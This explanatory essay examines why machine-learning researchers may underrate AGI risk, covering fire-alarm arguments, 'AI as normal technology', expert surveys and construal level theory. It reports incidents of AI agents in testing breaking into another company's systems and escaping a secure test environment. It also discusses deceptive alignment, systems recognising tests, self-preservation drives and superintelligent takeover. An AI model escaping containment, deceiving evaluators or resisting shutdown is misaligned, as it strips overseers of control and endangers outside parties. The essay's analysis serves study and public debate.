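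Another reader quoted an essay that traces the reluctance to the "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed after researchers had promised too much. Talk of AGI became disreputable, much as talk of nuclear fusion did. If this is the main cause, people should become less embarrassed as AI becomes more capable, even if they don't become braver.

### Whether anyone needs an alarm

Grace agrees that people tend to be slower to act on a danger when others are watching, but she doubts that they are waiting for an alarm or need one. Real fire alarms often fail to do what Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rang, but people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant. An evacuation expert said diners could see the smoke and hear the alarm but thought they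 had time to finish their meals. Grace suspects that when alarms do get people out, it is often because they wake people who are asleep or because some authority has ordered everyone to leave.

She thinks concern normally grows in small steps. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another goes to look, and each reaction makes the next person more or less willing to worry aloud. Scientists and governments acted on the ozone hole and the risks of genetic engineering without, as far as she knows, any single event that made worrying respectable. She also doubts that people are mainly ashamed of being afraid. Wearing a heavy-duty mask in public feels much the same to her as wearing a cape, so people may find it hard to do anything that others aren't doing.

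A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Grace's essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, replied that the rarity of alarms is the problem. The commenter argued that without some way to create common knowledge, people fail to act in time, as they did with COVID, the Challenger disaster and Chernobyl. Each side chose its own examples, so neither set settles the question. But Grace partly concedes the point in a footnote, where she writes that she suspects the gradual process will come too late with AI.

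Yudkowsky wrote that there would be no fire alarm, "Period", although later in the essay he allowed that future events might change the situation in ways he couldn't foresee. His advice against waiting doesn't depend on an alarm being impossible. Suppose a researcher sees a 40% chance of a clear signal that comes early enough for her to do useful work. If she waits for it, she has a 60% chance of contributing nothing in time. People will know more later about which work is useful, but that advantage of waiting would have to be large to make up for the risk.

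He ends by offering a choice between acting despite the uncertainty and waiting until it is too late to help much, and that choice does depend on the stronger claim. If the signs become clearer gradually, a researcher can also decide now what would change her mind. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed such warning signs, which he called "canaries". The EA Forum discussion *New article from Oren Etzioni* includes the reply that they help only if there is ample time between the warning and AGI. Grace suggests choosing measurable benchmarks in advance and getting people with authority to agree on the precautions that should follow. Yudkowsky suggests that people who plan to work on alignment later spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan they can, and publish it even if it is bad.

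Grace also points out that the lack of an alarm is a reason not to count on one, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous. A researcher who has looked at the arguments and finds the risk negligible has no reason to change her mind on learning that there will be no alarm.

### What has happened since 2023

The month after Bensinger's post, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two of the most cited researchers in the field, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. ChatGPT had come out six months earlier, but the field had never agreed to treat such a product as a signal to act, so Grace's picture of concern spreading gradually fits better than that of an alarm.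 The statement is strong evidence against the third claim for people as senior as the signatories, but weaker evidence about the ordinary researchers Bensinger had in mind, because a doctoral student is less protected by her reputation if colleagues think she is being silly.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a lab, from a fire alarm, which is a milestone that people agree means AGI is near. The incident therefore doesn't contradict the second claim, but it counts somewhat against the third, since OpenAI chose an alarming description for its own accident.

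The company leaders soon went further. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported for the Associated Press that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. In 2017 Yudkowsky had imagined the heads of major AI groups still writing articles against fears about AGI when it was almost finished. He said he had made up the details, but the leading companies have moved the other way on this point. Their quick agreement looks like what Bensinger expected to happen once one person spoke up, except that Altman and Hassabis had already spoken publicly by signing the 2023 statement.

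It is less clear whether fear of looking foolish keeps employees quiet. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios in November that many staff no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. If staff are debating the matter, they can evidently voice such worries at work. Speaking publicly may still be risky for them, but confidentiality agreements and fear of losing their jobs would explain any reluctance at least as well as fear of looking foolish.

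Speaking up has not made it easy to act. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asking the government to support a global slowdown. On 18 September four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, arguing that rivals who agree to slow down are breaking antitrust law. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

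The smoke-filled room is a poor model for this stage of the problem. Someone who walks out of a burning building is safe whether or not anyone follows, so common knowledge of the fire may be enough to empty it. A company that stops alone gets much less protection, because its rivals can still build the dangerous system. The companies probably have to admit they are worried first, but they also need an agreement that each can trust the others to keep. In his essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them.

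A company can still do something about its own systems. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. Yudkowsky's "law of continued failure" holds that an institution which handles a danger badly now will not suddenly handle it well after the next shock. The pauses are more of a response than the law suggests, but the second escape fits it.

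## Judging AGI by familiar systems, and extinction from a distance

Bensinger's third explanation is that many people in ML judge AGI by the AI systems they know, which have been harmless, so even researchers who aren't afraid of looking foolish may see no reason to raise an alarm. His example in *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. AlphaGo's harmlessness is evidence about AGI only to the extent that AGI resembles AlphaGo in the ways that matter for safety. AlphaGo could only choose moves in a game. It had no knowledge of its operators and no means of interfering with them, whereas an AI able to automate all human thinking could have both.

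Hardly anyone expected a Go program to be dangerous, including the people who fear AGI. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and thinks AlphaGo was 99% likely to be harmless whether or not AGI will be. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, her new estimate is

(0.1 × 0.99) ÷ (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.1,

which is where she started. She can lower it only if she thinks that dangerous AGI would probably have been preceded by dangerous Go programs.

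Bensinger complains that people rarely claim openly that AGI will resemble familiar systems, yet they plan as though they were sure of it. They assume that aligning AGI will be about as hard as the field's earlier problems, so the usual amount of effort will be enough.

He supports this with a passage from Yudkowsky's essay *Beyond the Reach of God*. Yudkowsky writes that he once believed human extinction "was not allowed", and that other people trust democracy or technology in a similar way, accepting that these sometimes do harm but not that they could end in permanent disaster. He replies that nobody is there to forbid such a disaster, and that we live in a world "where challenges are not calibrated to your skills". Teachers set exams that a prepared student can pass, but nobody chose how hard alignment would be. The passage is therefore no evidence that alignment is difficult, and Bensinger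 himself thinks it is solvable in principle.

A supportive reader on LessWrong thought much of Bensinger's account came down to people extrapolating from past evidence. The reader found this more useful than the explanation that people haven't sat down to think, because someone who thinks harder may make the same mistake. But the reader called such extrapolation "unhelpful" for AGI, which goes further than Bensinger does. Under his rule, past cases count to the extent that they are similar, and anyone forecasting AGI has to reason from something that has already happened.

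### The case for treating AI as normal

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton critics of AI risk estimates, defend comparing AI to past technologies such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

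Their argument about speed separates inventing a method from making products, and both from the slow process by which people and organisations learn to use those products. Electric power did little for measured productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, partly because engineers couldn't safely let them learn from millions of crashes.

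The safety argument is that organisations give a system power over important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a system might behave well only until it has enough power to do otherwise, which researchers call deceptive alignment, but they regard this as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception, and institutions can maintain defences that don't depend on the system being honest, such as financial controls and good cybersecurity.

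This is the explicit argument that Bensinger said was missing, but it doesn't refute his diagnosis, which was about people who rely on the likeness without arguing for it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the diagnosis some support in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), where they report that their framework is "widely shared, albeit implicitly" and that many readers find it almost tautological. Bensinger would call that an unexamined assumption. It could also be common sense, as Narayanan and Kapoor would call it, since people can be right about something they have never examined.

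Their comparison of AGI to electricity is weakest on testing, because a generator works the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it. If an AI system can recognise a test, its good record in minor tasks is weaker evidence of what it will do with more power. The guide also places AI's risks in deployment rather than development, but OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that testing a system that can reach the outside world is already a kind of deployment, but then their safeguards would have to start inside the laboratory.

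Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of AI risk because there is no reference class for it, yet they take past technologies as their guide to how AI will develop. The two positions are compatible, because the history of electricity can suggest that adoption will be slow without giving a probability of extinction. But if that history is too unlike AI to support an estimate of 10%, it is hard to see how it could support one near zero. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that it does. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the question.

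They describe only what they consider the median outcome, and the guide warns that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale". Bensinger would want to know what happens in that case. Their answer is resilience, or limiting the damage from whatever goes wrong. Many of the measures they propose, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help whether or not they are right, but others would not. For example, they cautiously favour releasing powerful models openly, so that power doesn't collect in a few companies, and admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving soon could accept most of their programme but would have good reason to hesitate over open release.

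### Replies and second thoughts

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a reply from a group of forecasters who expect AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years. They object that Narayanan and Kapoor infer slow adoption from the wrong kind of AI, such as a tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. A hospital had to buy such a tool, install it and train its staff, whereas language models are general enough that doctors simply started using them. The forecasters cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two figures measure different things, so they can both be right. The two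 sides are arguing about which systems future AI will resemble, as Bensinger asked people to do.

The forecasters call self-improvement their key point of disagreement. A laboratory that uses AI to speed up its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so a better design won't remove them. But they concede in a footnote to the guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself.

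By 2026 that concession had become more prominent. At ICML in July, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as an example. He adds in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) that he takes the possibility seriously but isn't losing much sleep over it. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organisation, one of whose main tasks is to measure progress towards self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. This is evidence about whether AI can do open-ended research alone, but AI could fail such a test and still make human researchers much faster.

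Narayanan hasn't given up the comparison itself. In October he argued on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026) that AI is similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies for them to serve as a road map. A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that his and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well be why it is popular, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Bensinger's post has the same limit, because showing that researchers hold a view out of habit doesn't show that the view is false.

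### How experts divide

The journalist Derek Thompson argues that the most urgent disputes about AI policy are really disagreements about how normal AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found something similar among AI experts. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 replied. Following Bensinger, he defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four from ML and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. They then read a short text and rated the statements again.

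The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is generally overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. The first cluster fits Bensinger's description of people who treat AGI as ordinary software, though these respondents stated that view explicitly when asked. About 37% of respondents agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives.

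Only 27% of respondents thought that existing ML methods can produce AGI. This matters for Bensinger's argument because researchers who think AGI will need quite different methods have less reason to be reassured by the systems they know. But they have a reason to think AGI is further away, and 42% of all respondents agreed that it is too far off to be worth worrying about.

Many respondents also held the middling views that puzzle Bensinger. Forty-three per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares total 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two answers are consistent, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still take it seriously.

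Field attributes low concern to unfamiliarity with the safety literature. He asked people how well they knew terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The better people knew it, the less they tended to agree that the risks are overstated. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which covers methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought that we can always switch AI off, compared with 41% of those who didn't.

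The correlation for instrumental convergence is −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Much of even this weak correlation may come from the ten respondents, out of 111, who worked on AI safety. Most of them came through the fellowship that funded the survey. They knew the terms well, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 among academics.

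The link could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. The reading experiment could in principle have separated the two explanations, because Field assigned the texts at random. One was a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, and another was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. None of the texts clearly changed readers' minds. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, and five minutes of reading gives people little familiarity with a field. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey who had hardly thought about the subject still gave a median risk estimate of 5%, so unfamiliarity doesn't reduce the estimate to zero.

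In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them. They then paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which each pair differed.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
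|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements are about causes or forecasts. Koçak and colleagues sum up the debate as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something its makers design and can therefore predict and control, while pessimists tend to see a process whose abilities and failures people can't fully foresee. In one of their examples, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues from past cases that every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, replies that an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance. Even if LeCun's history is accurate, it doesn't settle the matter, because it includes only dangers that people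 survived.

The study's podcast guests argue about extinction, so they differ from the quiet majority Bensinger had in mind. Even so, the study makes his account look incomplete, because people who spell out their reasons still disagree about how AI works and where it is going. In the study, 76% of conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise, so leaving assumptions unstated is normal, and not only among people who are calm about AGI. However, the language models had to infer those premises and may have attributed some arguments to speakers who never had them in mind.

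### Extinction in far mode

The fourth explanation is about extinction itself, and would apply even to someone whose beliefs about AI were all correct. Bensinger lists it last but puts it first in his closing summary, where he writes that people don't take the risks seriously because they "feel weird and abstract".

He draws on construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman. It holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant from them, whether in time, space, social connection or likelihood. Someone planning to move house next year may think about starting a new life, but a week before the move they will think about packing boxes. By this measure, human extinction is more distant than a death in the family.

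This point draws on Yudkowsky's essay *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*, where he argues that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Human extinction would include the death of everyone the reader loves, every child and every citizen of every country. Yet people who would be horrified by a plan to destroy Paris discuss extinction calmly, and some who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He thinks the phrase "end of the world" makes people think of myths and films rather than events like the 1918 flu, which killed 25 to 50 million people.

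Yudkowsky presents this as his own observation, and it doesn't depend on construal level theory, which Bensinger adds as an explanation. The evidence for that theory is weaker than it once looked. Courtney Soderberg and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*, combined 267 experiments and found a medium-sized effect, nearly half a standard deviation. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed that literature in 2022, allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and concluded that it substantially overstates both the evidence for the theory and the size of its effects. Many of the experiments also measured only modest things, such as whether people describe locking a door as "securing the house" or as "putting a key in the lock". Even a reliable effect of that kind would fall far short of explaining why someone is calm about a 10% chance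 of dying.

Under the theory, far-mode thinking could also be a result of low concern rather than its cause. If unlikely and remote things seem abstract, a researcher may think abstractly about extinction because she already considers it unlikely or far off.

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested how people judge extinction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with about 2,500 participants in Britain and the United States. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They then asked whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. Most people thought extinction bad and worth preventing, but only about a quarter of one American group chose the last two, which differ in whether humanity has a future. When the catastrophe sterilised people and killed nobody, the share rose to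 nearly half. When participants learned that survivors would build a far better world, it rose to about three-quarters.

Schubert and colleagues concluded that people concentrate on the immediate deaths and neglect the lost future, whereas Yudkowsky thinks people lose sight of the deaths. The results are still compatible with his claim that the description matters, because the study's questions spelled out how many people would die, which the word "extinction" doesn't do. They also suggest that stating the deaths is an easy remedy. Bensinger's argument only requires people to consider those deaths, since a researcher has reason enough to avoid a disaster that would kill everyone alive, whatever she thinks about future generations. The study can't show whether people who judge an outcome to be terrible will do anything about it.

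Field's survey came close to testing the remedy. One of his four texts was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which he chose as a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future. It changed opinions about as little as the news article did. One respondent dismissed one of the texts as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". The result doesn't support the hope that a more vivid story will be enough, though the groups were small and Field measured opinions about AI, not how real extinction felt to respondents or what they were willing to do.

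Commenters on LessWrong argued at length about conservatism and hardly mentioned this fourth explanation, perhaps because it is hard to dispute someone else's state of mind. One objection is that if extinction belongs with myth and prophecy, far mode could make people more afraid of it as well as less. Stories about the end of the world have attracted believers for thousands of years, and abstract thinking can leave out obstacles as well as victims. For example, it is easy to imagine a superintelligence taking over the world if one doesn't ask where it gets its electricity or who repairs its machines.

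Concrete thinking does not always lead to alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor support their case for calm with details about factory layouts, hospital software and accident rules, while the pessimists' accounts of superintelligence are often more abstract. Near-mode thinking can help a researcher take a risk seriously and help her estimate its size, and Bensinger's argument relies mostly on the first use. If she imagines her own family among the dead, she may take a 10% risk from AI as seriously as a 10% risk from a medical operation. To find out whether 10% is the right figure, she has to think just as concretely about how the disaster would happen and what might prevent it.
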